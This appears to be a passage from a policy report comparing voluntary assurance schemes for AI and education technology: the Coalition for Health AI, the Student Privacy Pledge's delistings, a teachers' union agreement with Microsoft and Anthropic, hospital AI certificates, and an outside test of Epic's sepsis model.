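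CHAI has faced this choice at least twice. Shamim Nemati, a professor of medicine at the University of California San Diego, told Reader that he would prefer government-regulated clinical trials at several sites. Anderson replied that laboratories using past patient records would cost less. That is true, but past records can't show how doctors and patients will respond to a tool in use. The coalition's model cards involve a similar compromise. They describe training data only in general terms, which protects startups' secrets but gives hospitals less to check.

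Bommasani and colleagues accept both worries. They call for independent checks but also warn against burdensome requirements that unfairly help established companies. As an example of a way to address both, they cite California's pesticide regulation, which combines fines for violations with targeted support for better pest management, so that smaller producers can afford to improve. Kalkar and colleagues would charge companies for verification on a sliding scale. Both proposals keep the test strict and change who bears the cost. Some improvements avoid the conflict between strict tests and fair competition. For example, a consortium can publish its pass mark and its number of failures at almost no cost to a small member.

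### Whether private bodies should act as regulators

Some critics object to private regulation even when the tests are good and affordable. O'Neill and Makary called the Biden administration's approach "regulatory outsourcing". They wrote that the health department would not let CHAI, or any other nonprofit, think tank or company, operate as an implicitly government-backed regulator. O'Neill made a narrower objection in Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*, saying that companies may team up and say what they like, but that CHAI was neither the regulator nor the only route to his department. Anderson doesn't claim otherwise, and describes the coalition as bringing people together to develop best practices, according to Periop Leader (2025).

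Kalkar and colleagues apply much the same principle to the licensed verifiers they favour, whose findings should be "evidence, not verdicts". Lawmakers would decide which risks and uses require verification, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide how to act on the results. Kalkar and colleagues disagree with O'Neill and Makary about public support. They want legislation that makes companies pay for verification, while the two officials refused to have taxpayers fund assurance laboratories or any regulatory model the government can't hold accountable.

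Evidence can become almost decisive, though. Connecticut's pilot programme for verifiers lets approved companies obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. And if most hospitals refused to buy without a particular certificate, that certificate would work much like a licence, even if its issuer didn't call it one.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could answer.

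1. Can a product fail? Critics expect pass marks that every member already meets, and published failures would answer them.
2. Does a breach cost a member anything? Defenders count on lost sales and legal exposure. Critics doubt that a consortium will expose or expel a company that helps to fund it.
3. Do members behave better than similar companies that stayed out? Defenders need an improvement that membership caused, and critics need to show that the label made no difference to conduct.
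4. Are outside evaluators any freer? Advocates of outside testing stress its independence, but Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators they already hire.
5. Can better design fix the problem? Reformers think that rules on voting, payment and publication can take control of the test away from the companies that take it. O'Neill and Makary would keep regulatory power out of private hands however well the scheme is designed, so evidence on this point could persuade the reformers' other critics but perhaps not them.

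## Education: what happened to companies that broke a shared pledge

The Student Privacy Pledge ran from 2014 to April 2025, so its record is complete, unlike those of newer AI schemes. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, created it with the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body. The pledge covered privacy and data security, not AI safety, but it worked like many consortium schemes: companies made a public promise, schools could consider it when choosing products, and the organiser could delist anyone who broke it. Nearly 500 companies signed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025).

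### How the pledge worked

Signatories of the Student Privacy Pledge made about a dozen commitments on how they would collect, keep, use and share students' information. The Future of Privacy Forum read each applicant's privacy policy and terms of service and asked for changes where they fell short. Nearly every applicant changed its "privacy practices and/or policies" to get in, according to the Forum's *How the Student Privacy Pledge Bolsters Legal Requirements*, a defence of the pledge that came out shortly before the pledge was revised in 2020.

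If so, the Pledge changed something at almost every company that joined. But the "and/or" means this may include companies that only rewrote their privacy policies, which is easy to do without changing how they handle data. The Forum also counted 436 signatories, and well over 1,000 applications since June 2016. The Pledge had already reached 300 signatories in 2016, according to Ferrari, who led a 2021 critique for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. It therefore gained roughly 136 companies on net while receiving more than 1,000 applications. Some companies may have applied twice or left later, and the Forum didn't say how many it refused. Even so, its admission review may well have kept out more companies than delisting removed.

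The promises added little to the law. The Future of Privacy Forum meant them to "concisely detail existing federal law and regulatory guidance", according to its *Student Privacy Pledge* page. But signing increased a company's legal exposure, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general could treat a broken promise as deception, and many schools copied the commitments into contracts that they could enforce themselves.

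Ferrari thought the pledge's wording was too loose to support much enforcement. The 2020 version exempted "de-identified" information without defining it, so a company might have replaced each student's name with an ID number and claimed the exemption. The pledge also covered only services meant for schools, so a company with one qualifying product could call itself a signatory while its other products fell outside the pledge. Ferrari's more basic objection was that the Forum had no routine for checking signatories after admitting them, which left outsiders to discover any broken promises.

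### Illuminate, Raptor and PowerSchool

Illuminate Education sold schools software for tracking grades and attendance. An intruder had access to its student records from 28 December 2021 to 8 January 2022. In March 2022, New York City announced that the breach had compromised data on about 820,000 current and former students, and later estimates of the total across several states reached 3 million. The records included immigration status, disciplinary history and eligibility for special education.

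Illuminate Education had signed the Student Privacy Pledge, promising to run a comprehensive security programme and obey applicable law, which in New York explicitly required encryption. The Future of Privacy Forum began its review after the press had reported a data breach at Illuminate and the company had confirmed it. In several exchanges, Illuminate would not state that it had encrypted all student information in storage and in transit, according to the Forum's *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge*. In August 2022 the Forum delisted the company and referred the matter to the FTC and the attorneys general of California and New York. The 74's *Illuminate Ed Pulled from 'Student Privacy Pledge' After Massive Data Breach* reported that the Forum had never removed a signatory before.

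Raptor Technologies, which makes school safety software, had a better outcome in 2024. Security researchers had found about 4 million records online that anyone could open without a password, some with personal information on students, parents and staff. The Future of Privacy Forum concluded that Raptor had misconfigured its cloud storage and had given outsiders no specific contact for reporting security problems. However, Raptor already had regular outside audits and fixed both faults quickly. The Forum restored Raptor's pledge status, according to *FPF Restores Raptor Technologies to the Student Privacy Pledge*.

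Raptor said it had secured the data soon after learning of the problem, so the review probably played no part in that repair. The Forum is more likely to have contributed to the new reporting contact. It also wrote to every other signatory about both faults, which was useful but would not appear in a count of delistings.

PowerSchool, whose software holds student records for school districts, confirmed early in 2025 that someone had stolen personal information on students and teachers. It had made the same security promise as Illuminate. Public information suggested that the breached account lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge*, PowerSchool gave the Forum no further information within the standard 30-day review, and the Forum removed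 it. The penalty lasted less than three months because the Forum retired the whole Pledge on 25 April, which ended every other company's listing too.

Regulators took much longer than the Forum. When the Forum removed Illuminate from the Pledge in 2022, no federal or state authority had brought a case against a company for breaking it, according to The 74. California, Connecticut and New York announced a $5.1 million settlement with Illuminate in November 2025, and the FTC announced its own case the next month, more than three years after the Forum's referral. Texas sued PowerSchool in September 2025. It is hard to credit the Pledge with any of these cases, because New York's education department was already investigating Illuminate when the Forum made its referral, and breaches on this scale attract regulators anyway.

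### Two delistings among 498 signatories

The Future of Privacy Forum at one point listed 498 signatories. Two delistings make

2 / 498 = 0.4 per cent

over a decade. A defender could take so low a share as a sign that signatories kept their promises, and a critic could take it as a sign that the Forum looked away. The figure supports neither conclusion, because it leaves out how many companies broke a promise. If five did, the Forum removed 40 per cent of the offenders. If 100 did, it removed 2 per cent of them. Both cases produce the same 0.4 per cent, and without routine inspections nobody could tell them apart.

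The share also leaves out companies that the Forum persuaded to change. The Forum said it would rather bring a signatory into compliance than remove it, because the Pledge would no longer bind the company after removal. Any pledge whose heaviest penalty is removal has this problem. It is a reason to write the promises into contracts with schools, where they can still apply after a company is removed. It is a weaker reason to keep an offender on the list, because schools then see the same label on that company as on every other signatory.

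Doug Levin, who directs the K12 Security Information eXchange, told The 74 that the Forum had considered delisting only when national media took notice. He thought it removed Illuminate to protect its own reputation and that of other signatories. In 2018, the Forum put the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions exam, under review after an investigation found it was selling student data. The Forum reinstated it a year later. In 2020, Consumer Reports found that the College Board was sending student data to advertising platforms, and it was still a signatory in good standing two years later.

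The known reviews broadly fit Levin's point about what prompts action, although they can't show how many complaints the Forum settled privately. His view of the motive is harder to test, because an organiser that cared only about students would also have acted after a breach affecting millions of them.

The incentives to keep the pledge were weak. A signatory deciding whether to pay for better security would have known that its failings would come to light only if an intruder, a researcher or a reporter found them. By the time the Forum acted, the breach had usually done more damage to the company than delisting could. New York City, for example, had already told its teachers to stop using Illuminate's tools.

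### Why the Forum ended the pledge

By 2025 more than 40 states had passed student privacy laws that applied to education companies whether or not they had signed the Pledge, and many of these laws required more than the Pledge did. John Verdi, the Forum's senior vice president for policy, said the Pledge had served its purpose and that its creators had not designed it for the problems of AI (Mollenkamp, 2025, *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away*). The Forum suggested that companies instead sign a federal cybersecurity pledge and join a standard data protection agreement. The Pledge still binds signatories for data they collected while it was running.

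GoGuardian, a student-monitoring company, told Mollenkamp that it would continue to meet all the requirements, which it called "widely considered to be standard practices for the industry". The Pledge changed little if those practices were already standard before 2014, but if it made them standard, it changed a great deal, including at companies that never signed.

The state laws make it very hard to choose between these explanations, because they pushed signatories and non-signatories in the same direction. The Forum claims some influence on the laws, and notes that California's student privacy law, versions of which at least 19 other states have adopted, echoes the Pledge's commitments. But California passed that law in 2014, the year the Pledge began, so the resemblance doesn't show which influenced the other.

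### EDSAFE's principles and planned benchmark

Some of the Pledge's supporters now back EDSAFE. Erin Mote, who leads the alliance, endorsed the 2020 Pledge as the "gold standard in the edtech industry". SIIA, which co-founded the Pledge, sits on EDSAFE's steering committee. According to the alliance, Karl Rectanus, the chair of its Industry Council, worked in partnership with SIIA when the council launched in May 2024. GoGuardian was among the founding members.

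Council members agree to "work toward" policies, practices and products consistent with the SAFE framework. They also advocate for public policy in line with it, so the council is partly a lobbying group. The founder of one member company, AI Coach by Edthena, said the framework gave developers and educators a shared language for discussing whether a tool suits a particular classroom.

Council membership, though, is a weaker check on companies' conduct than the Pledge was. The Forum read applicants' policies before admitting them and could name the clause that Illuminate appeared to have broken. EDSAFE announced no test or penalty when it launched the council, and the phrase "work toward" is too vague to enforce.

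The alliance has since started work on something closer to a real benchmark. In July 2026, it and Arizona State University's education college proposed a test of generative AI based on the learning sciences, the study of how people learn. According to the university's *Future-Proofing Human Flourishing* (2026), the test would cover 15 domains under three pillars: cognitive foundations, pedagogical design and measurement accountability. The university calls the proposal a working document and is still asking what the benchmark should measure, so no product has a score on it.

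1EdTech, a standards consortium and another founding member of the council, introduced a rubric that suppliers use to assess how their own generative AI products handle data. A school can use the answers to compare products, but it has to trust that each supplier answered accurately.

In Education Week (2025), Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, said of a separate AI education pledge that she wanted "fewer pledges and more proactive action", with the federal government checking for false promises about safety and effectiveness. England has gone further towards this than the United States, at least on paper.

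### England's product standards

England's Department for Education published safety standards for generative AI products in January 2025. A year later, according to its *Generative AI* (2025), it added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Other sections cover filtering, monitoring, security and testing. Davies (2026) writes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that student views shaped many of the additions. He suspected that many tools in or near classrooms would not yet comply, which would mean the standards asked for more than suppliers were already doing.

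Suppliers have mostly judged their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), whose software is in 2,300 schools, published a table setting out how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the department develop and refine those standards. Oak National Academy, which supplies curriculum materials and an AI lesson assistant, also claims to do better than the standards require (Urquhart, *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*).

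Both claims may be correct, although Teachmate had a chance to steer the text towards what its product already did. The department could only "encourage industry" to comply, in the words of a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*. During debate on a schools bill, the government rejected amendments that would have set clear standards for classroom technology, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*.

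Outside audits suggest that suppliers' own accounts are unreliable. The EDDS Institute told Parliament's Education Committee that it had audited ten widely used education platforms in the United Kingdom between September and December 2025. Its auditors read each company's documents, inspected the system and had staff walk them through it, then compared the written claims with what they saw. Companies generally relied on policies and paperwork to show compliance, rather than on controls that the auditors could verify. In several cases they could not produce basic evidence, such as a completed data protection risk assessment or proof of cybersecurity testing.

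Compliance documents were an unreliable guide to safety. Some platforms with persuasive documents lacked working safeguards, while some technically sound ones had poor governance. A school that compared suppliers' documents could therefore have rejected the safer product.

The institute recommends independent audits, which it conducts itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It did not tell the committee how many of the ten platforms failed on each point, and ten platforms can't represent the whole market. It also kept the companies anonymous, citing legal and market sensitivity. Anonymity may have made companies more willing to open their systems, but it also means schools can't avoid the worst performers, which therefore lose no sales. Common Sense Media, by contrast, publishes ratings of named products.

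The department may soon check some products itself, through a certification scheme run in-house. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that it set out the plans on 10 November 2026, and that ministers said they might make participation a legal requirement if too few suppliers joined. A month earlier, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) had found few details and no clear answer on whether suppliers would have to join. The plans cover AI tutoring tools, platforms for special educational needs and the systems that hold schools' records, according to *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026).

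Suppliers have a reason to join that no consortium can offer, because the government might compel them. The government, rather than the industry, also decides whether to award or withdraw a certificate. The examination could still be weak, however. If officials mainly read documents, they might pass some of the platforms that troubled the EDDS auditors.

### The teachers' union agreement

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, chose to negotiate contracts directly with AI companies. Microsoft signed first, on 7 September 2026. Anthropic followed on 10 November (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*). The other party is the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training body that the union set up with money from AI companies.

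Education Week (2026) reported that the union's president, Randi Weingarten, had said in May that companies were slow to accept its standards because they would have to change their products. This is some evidence that the terms required more than what companies were already doing. But it comes from one side of the negotiation, and neither company has said which products it changed in order to sign.

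The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a far more specific agreement than the Pledge was. It addresses each weakness that the Forum's reviews found, as well as the lack of routine checks.

| Problem under the Student Privacy Pledge | Requirement in Microsoft's agreement |
|---|---|
| Illuminate would not confirm that it encrypted all student data | Encryption of data in storage and in transit, to named minimum standards |
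| PowerSchool's breached account reportedly lacked multi-factor authentication | Multi-factor authentication for all company staff with access to the data |
| Raptor had no specific contact for security reports | A programme through which outside researchers can report faults |
| The Forum did not routinely check signatories | A yearly attack test by an independent firm, with a summary to the academy within 30 days |

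Microsoft must also keep student and educator data out of model training, with a narrow exception for safety and security, and report data breaches within 72 hours. It may not offer students companion-style features that encourage emotional dependence.

Enforcement is slower than the union's publicity suggests. Weingarten called the agreement "iron-clad", according to the AFT. If the academy believes Microsoft has broken a term, the two sides first discuss a remedy. Microsoft then has a period that is "reasonable under the circumstances" to fix the problem, with no set deadline. While Microsoft is "diligently pursuing" a repair, the academy can't revoke its status merely because the work is unfinished. Disputes go to senior representatives on both sides. The academy or the union may revoke Microsoft's status and announce it publicly only after these steps, normally after giving the company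 five business days to comment on the announcement. Either can ask a court for an urgent order at any stage if students face continuing serious harm.

The Forum gave PowerSchool 30 days and then removed it. With the academy, a company could take much longer as long as it kept working on a repair. But revocation does not release Microsoft from terms already written into a district's contract, which solves the problem that made the Forum reluctant to delist anyone. Microsoft would also have to announce its removal on the web page where it lists its certifications.

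School districts have the stronger remedies. A district that asks for the protections and writes them into its own contract can end that contract over a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, and can sue for damages. Modan reports that Anthropic's terms will apply to its existing agreements with districts, although the copy Anthropic signed with the National Academy for AI Instruction also refers to customers that have opted in. The AFT (2026) expects the protections to be enforceable in thousands of schools.

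The agreement also has gaps. It leaves out general-purpose products, even when schools license them, so an ordinary office assistant on a student's laptop may not be covered. It lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice. Microsoft does not yet hold one of the certifications it requires, for the management of AI systems, for its education products. It aims to get that certificate by the end of 2027, almost 16 months into the two-year term.

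Companies may also use a product's de-identified usage data to improve that product, but not to train generative models. Unlike the 2020 Pledge, the agreement defines de-identified data. However, Sparks (2026) writes in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that AI models can often identify people by combining details from supposedly anonymous records, though researchers have not yet tested this on student data.

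The academy's funding could make it reluctant to accuse Microsoft of a breach. CBS News reported in *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to launch AI-training academy* that Microsoft had committed $12.5 million of the academy's planned $23 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. Microsoft's share was therefore about 54 per cent. Weingarten said the companies had kept their promise not to influence the training curriculum. The union can also revoke a company's status itself, and it answers to teachers who would be angry about a cover-up. Neither safeguard has yet been tested in a dispute with a funder.

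The agreement is mainly a contract about data and controls. It requires Microsoft to evaluate its protections against content on suicide, violence and other dangers, but sets no limit on how many harmful answers a chatbot may give children. Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the privacy terms, but Fairplay's *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026) also warned schools against concluding that the products were safe and effective for children. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the union's New York City affiliate and helped announce the agreement, still supports the city's one-year ban on student use of AI in most grades. He told Sparks that trained teachers should examine the materials before anyone considers lifting the ban.

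One clause requires Microsoft to pay, within 12 months, for an independent, peer-reviewed analysis of how AI products in schools perform for different groups of students, including how accessible they are. The academy or an independent university will choose the researchers, who control the methods and may publish whatever they find. Microsoft can't edit or delay their work. Districts and parents have no right to enforce this clause, so the academy and the union would have to pursue Microsoft if the analysis doesn't appear by September 2027.

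## Health care: planned testing laboratories and the certificates that followed

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) planned to have laboratories test AI products before hospitals bought them, which neither the Student Privacy Pledge nor EDSAFE had attempted. It proposed the laboratories in late 2023 and dropped the plan in early 2025. Health care organisations can now earn several AI certificates, one of them tied to CHAI's guidance, but these cover how an organisation manages AI and don't certify that any product works.

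### The plan for 30 laboratories

CHAI's leaders proposed the laboratories in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, an article in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. They wanted the laboratories to provide assurance that AI in health care is "fair, appropriate, valid, effective, and safe". According to Fierce Healthcare, they took the idea from regulated industries where independent assessors test products against defined safety standards. Two federal officials were among the co-authors: Micky Tripathi, then national coordinator for health information technology, and Troy Tazbaz of the FDA.

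Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, promoted a network of about 30 laboratories that would cover the country's regions and populations. He said at least 32 companies were interested in supplying technology to validate AI tools.

In October 2024 about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss how the laboratories would work. They were still asking who the main customers would be, who would pay for the tests, how poorer hospitals would get the results and how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

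It was hard to decide who should pay for testing. If vendors paid, the laboratories would depend on the companies they tested, but if hospitals paid, each would have a reason to wait for another to go first. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and would save each of 50 hospitals $20,000 in wasted spending. The test is worth $1 million to the group, but no single hospital would buy it. A consortium could solve this by collecting $4,000 from each hospital. CHAI was unusually well placed to try because its members included hundreds of health systems.

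Conflicts of interest were harder to fix with money, because vendors would have had to entrust their intellectual property to medical centres that might be developing their own AI.

The Biden administration promoted the idea before CHAI had settled any of this. Andrea Palm, the deputy health secretary, announced in September 2024 that the government would launch a national network of assurance laboratories. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare at the time that he didn't know what the announcement meant. In its strategic plan for AI, published days before President Trump took office in January 2025, the health department cited the JAMA article but said only that it might consider making rules to support such schemes.

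### From testing products to monitoring them

Anderson says the laboratory plan collapsed near the start of Trump's second term, after hospitals told him they were struggling to keep track of the AI they had already installed. CHAI therefore turned to AI governance, which in a hospital means checking whether each tool still works, is drifting in performance, and works equally well for different groups of patients.

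CHAI did not announce the change until June 2025, and even then Anderson described it as a difference in "naming conventions". On 3 June he told a members' meeting that the laboratories were "not dead". He has since called the concept a misstep. The BeeKeeper AI project on heart failure algorithms was probably the closest CHAI came to opening a laboratory.

BeeKeeper became one of CHAI's "assurance resource providers", along with Signal1, Ferrum, ALIGNMT AI and LensAI (now Complira). Most of these companies sell hospitals software or services for managing AI. Mara Lederman, Signal1's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that health systems were finding that processes designed for a few pilots would not work for 100 or 300 tools. The providers agreed to follow CHAI's standards and build CHAI's products into their own. Signal1, for example, can produce reports in CHAI's model card format.

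This arrangement has one advantage over a laboratory that vendors pay, because Signal1's customer is the hospital, which wants to know if a tool is failing. However, the hospital learns this only after installing the tool, and it has no obligation to tell the next buyer.

Anderson's explanation is that doctors and nurses turned out to be more interested in monitoring than in tests before purchase. Yet he has also said hospitals' lawyers are insisting on external validation. Both can be true if hospitals want independent tests but would rather not pay for them.

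CHAI vetted the providers and for a time certified them. Signal1 signed its certification agreement in October 2025, but by 11 February 2026 CHAI had asked all the providers to immediately stop calling themselves certified. Signal1 could therefore use the term for about four months. CHAI said it was replacing the original scheme with a broader partner programme. It did not accuse any of the companies of failing a standard, so withdrawing the label was not an enforcement action.

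The label had already caused confusion. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reported that CHAI had certified two assurance laboratories, although the coalition had given up the network months earlier. The report may have been referring to two of the providers. A hospital executive who read it could reasonably have thought that CHAI's laboratories were open and testing products.

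### Who paid for the coalition

CHAI's founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement that Fierce Healthcare obtained. It is unclear whether this was the combined total or the amount each founder pledged, in which case the total would be at least $5 million.

Money from hospitals makes a consortium less dependent on vendors, which should help it write demanding standards. But according to one startup, CHAI also made revenue-sharing agreements with some startups instead of charging them a membership fee. The terms are not public.

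Revenue sharing makes membership affordable for companies with little cash, but it also gives CHAI a financial interest in their sales. Suppose a startup sells $2 million of software a year and gives CHAI 5 per cent, or $100,000. If losing CHAI's approval would halve the startup's sales, withdrawing it would cost CHAI $50,000 a year. With a flat fee, CHAI would lose money only if the startup left. It isn't known whether any of the startups that share revenue were also among the providers CHAI vetted. If they were, CHAI had a stronger financial reason to keep approving them than an auditor on a fixed fee would have.

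### The attack from Washington

When CHAI relaunched as a non-profit in March 2024, Tripathi and Tazbaz joined its board as non-voting members. In June, Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA, asking about its part in the laboratories and warning it against handing its responsibilities to groups that did not include small businesses in their governance. Both officials left the board in July. Tripathi said he resigned because he had become the health department's chief AI officer, while the FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level.

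The larger attack came in October 2025, when the health officials O'Neill and Makary published their article in the Washington Examiner. They compared CHAI to Boeing and wrote that the previous administration had given it "the power to regulate and stifle health-tech startups". They also objected that CHAI had Biden appointees on its board while the health department was planning outside audits of AI developers, which CHAI was a leading candidate to conduct. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, shared the article and called CHAI a "cartel".

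The claim about regulatory power is hard to reconcile with events. CHAI never opened a laboratory, and the officials on its board had no vote and had left 15 months before the article appeared. The complaint about conflicts of interest is better supported. Two officials helped write a proposal for a private network, sat on the board of the body that would run it, and worked for a department that later cited the proposal in its strategic plan.

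Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, stepped down from its board. Both companies had guaranteed seats on an advisory board, so their departure reduced the influence that critics had complained about. It also showed that a voluntary body can be vulnerable when its largest members want to avoid conflict with the government.

Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the attack surprised him because the administration had requested its earlier meetings with CHAI. He said people mistake the coalition's interest in transparency for an attempt to be a "quasi-regulatory entity or a gatekeeper". He also said no health care provider had left and several had joined since, including Emory and the University of Texas.

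### Capture or poor management

There is little direct evidence that CHAI was lax, mainly because it never set a pass mark for products. The existing evidence concerns its providers, which earned approval partly by adopting CHAI's own standards and products. CHAI may also have had a share in some of their revenue. Those are poor incentives for a certifier, but nobody has shown that CHAI approved a company it should have rejected.

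Under the plan for laboratories, startups risked having to submit their products to competitors, as the investor Julie Yoo described. This would have been hard to avoid if the government had required laboratory approval. But it never did, and the laboratories never opened, so no startup lost a sale by failing one of their tests. The providers CHAI chose also included several startups. O'Neill's narrower claim, that young companies felt they had to join, could still be right. Such a company would have spent part of its revenue on a membership it didn't want.

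Most of the documented failures look like poor management. CHAI promised opening dates before its members had agreed on who would pay, then abandoned the plan and didn't tell them for months. An unnamed executive who had worked closely with the coalition told Fierce Healthcare that it had "thus far failed to deliver". Lederman defended CHAI by comparing it to a technology startup, which might change its language every three months. A hospital that chose a supplier in November because of its certificate needs the certificate to mean the same thing in February, even if such changes may be fine for a software company.

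Management is only part of the explanation. A consortium tends to build what its members will use and pay for, and CHAI's members had not agreed to pay for tests before purchase. The American Heart Association is working on a smaller version of the abandoned idea with Dandelion Health, a company that will help it validate predictive AI for heart and related diseases. A charity focused on one group of diseases may find it easier to decide who pays and what to test.

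### Certificates for organisations

CHAI did finish its governance guidance in 2026, and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, now certifies them on much the same subjects. The Joint Commission (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would work with CHAI to develop guidance and a certificate, which they planned to bring to more than 80 per cent of the country's health care organisations. HIT Consultant (2025) reported that the Joint Commission would base the certificate on CHAI's playbooks once they were finished. CHAI released the playbooks about a week before the certificate launched in June 2026, and Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* described the playbooks and certificate as "tightly aligned".

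The certificate is for hospitals and health systems, according to 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment managers. It covers five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and training and transparency. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that the certificate does not validate individual products. It also does not assess whether a hospital is using AI for an appropriate purpose, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

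This is a better division of labour than CHAI certifying its own partners, because one body wrote the guidance and another decides who meets the standard. However, a hospital earns the certificate by showing that it manages AI responsibly, and the company that built the AI doesn't have to show anything.

URAC, an independent accreditor of health care organisations, accepts both developers and users of AI for accreditation. According to Pennic (2026), in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*, the accreditation covers how an organisation manages AI in its daily work, including risk, monitoring and transparency. The American College of Radiology has a similar programme for radiology facilities, according to Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*.

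| Scheme | Who can apply | What it examines | First holders or sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission certification | Hospitals and health systems | Governance, data, risk and bias, monitoring, training | Hackensack Meridian Health |
| URAC accreditation | Developers and users of health AI | Management of AI over its lifetime, including risk and transparency | Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx |
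| American College of Radiology accreditation | Radiology facilities | Governance, deployment and monitoring | Ten pilot sites in 2027 |

Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey health system, illustrates the selection effect. In August 2026 it became the first organisation to earn the Joint Commission certificate. Its medical informatics chief said it had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). The certification scheme was two months old, so it can't be credited with Hackensack Meridian's good governance.

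There is one modest example of URAC accreditation constraining a developer. According to Pennic, the accreditation process led RediMinds, which develops AI for resolving payment disputes, to write formal rules about employees' use of unapproved AI tools, restrict what staff could type into public chatbots, and expand its disclosures. RediMinds might have made these changes anyway, and they don't show whether its software became more accurate.

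Both schemes publicise organisations that pass, but neither appears to have made a refusal public. This is a weak criticism of such new programmes, because early applicants probably expect to pass. It will become stronger if hundreds of organisations hold the certificates and outsiders still can't find out how many applicants failed.

Flexibility could also make the Joint Commission certificate hard to interpret. In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, Olsen (2026) reports that the Joint Commission's leaders said they designed the certificate for organisations ranging from major health systems to small rural clinics. The earlier guidance likewise let organisations interpret its policies flexibly and fit them into existing processes. That keeps costs down for a rural hospital, but two certified hospitals may do very different amounts of checking. The Joint Commission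 also has some reason to resolve doubtful cases in favour of the organisations it accredits and certifies, because it depends on their fees.

### An outside test of a sepsis alert

The best-known outside test of a hospital AI product predates all these certificates. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that estimated patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, but little independent evidence showed how well it worked.

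Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan tested the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the model's risk scores with whether patients later developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7 per cent.

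The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the team found 0.63.

The practical results were worse than that number may suggest. At the threshold Michigan used for alerts, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. It therefore caught 843, and the share of flagged stays that involved sepsis was

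843 / 6,971 = 12 per cent

Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 2,552 cases, the model identified only 183 that doctors had not already treated promptly with antibiotics.

One academic hospital can't represent every hospital, and Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model for local use as its customers should. The objection is fair regarding the accuracy a well-prepared hospital might achieve, but it also implies that Epic's own figures were a poor guide to what a hospital would get without that work.

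STAT, a health news outlet, reported in October 2022 that Epic had since overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and started recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The published test probably contributed to these changes, which addressed outsiders' criticisms, although Epic may also have been hearing complaints from customers.

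Later research suggested one reason the original model had looked better than it was. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model was partly picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so an evaluator who didn't look closely at when predictions were made could have rated it highly.

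One of CHAI's planned laboratories could have run much the same test before hospitals bought the model. The Joint Commission certificate instead depends on whether a hospital monitors its tools. Michigan might well have qualified because of this research, but the certificate would not have improved the alert. Other hospitals benefited because the researchers published their results with the product's name. A hospital that reaches the same finding through a private monitoring service can switch the tool off without telling other hospitals.

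### A benchmark for medical advice

Many newer products rely on general-purpose language models, which need a different kind of test. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by researchers at Stanford and Harvard, describes a benchmark in the strict sense, built from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist. Experts judged 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for likely benefit or harm, and the team scored the recommendations of 31 models against those judgements.

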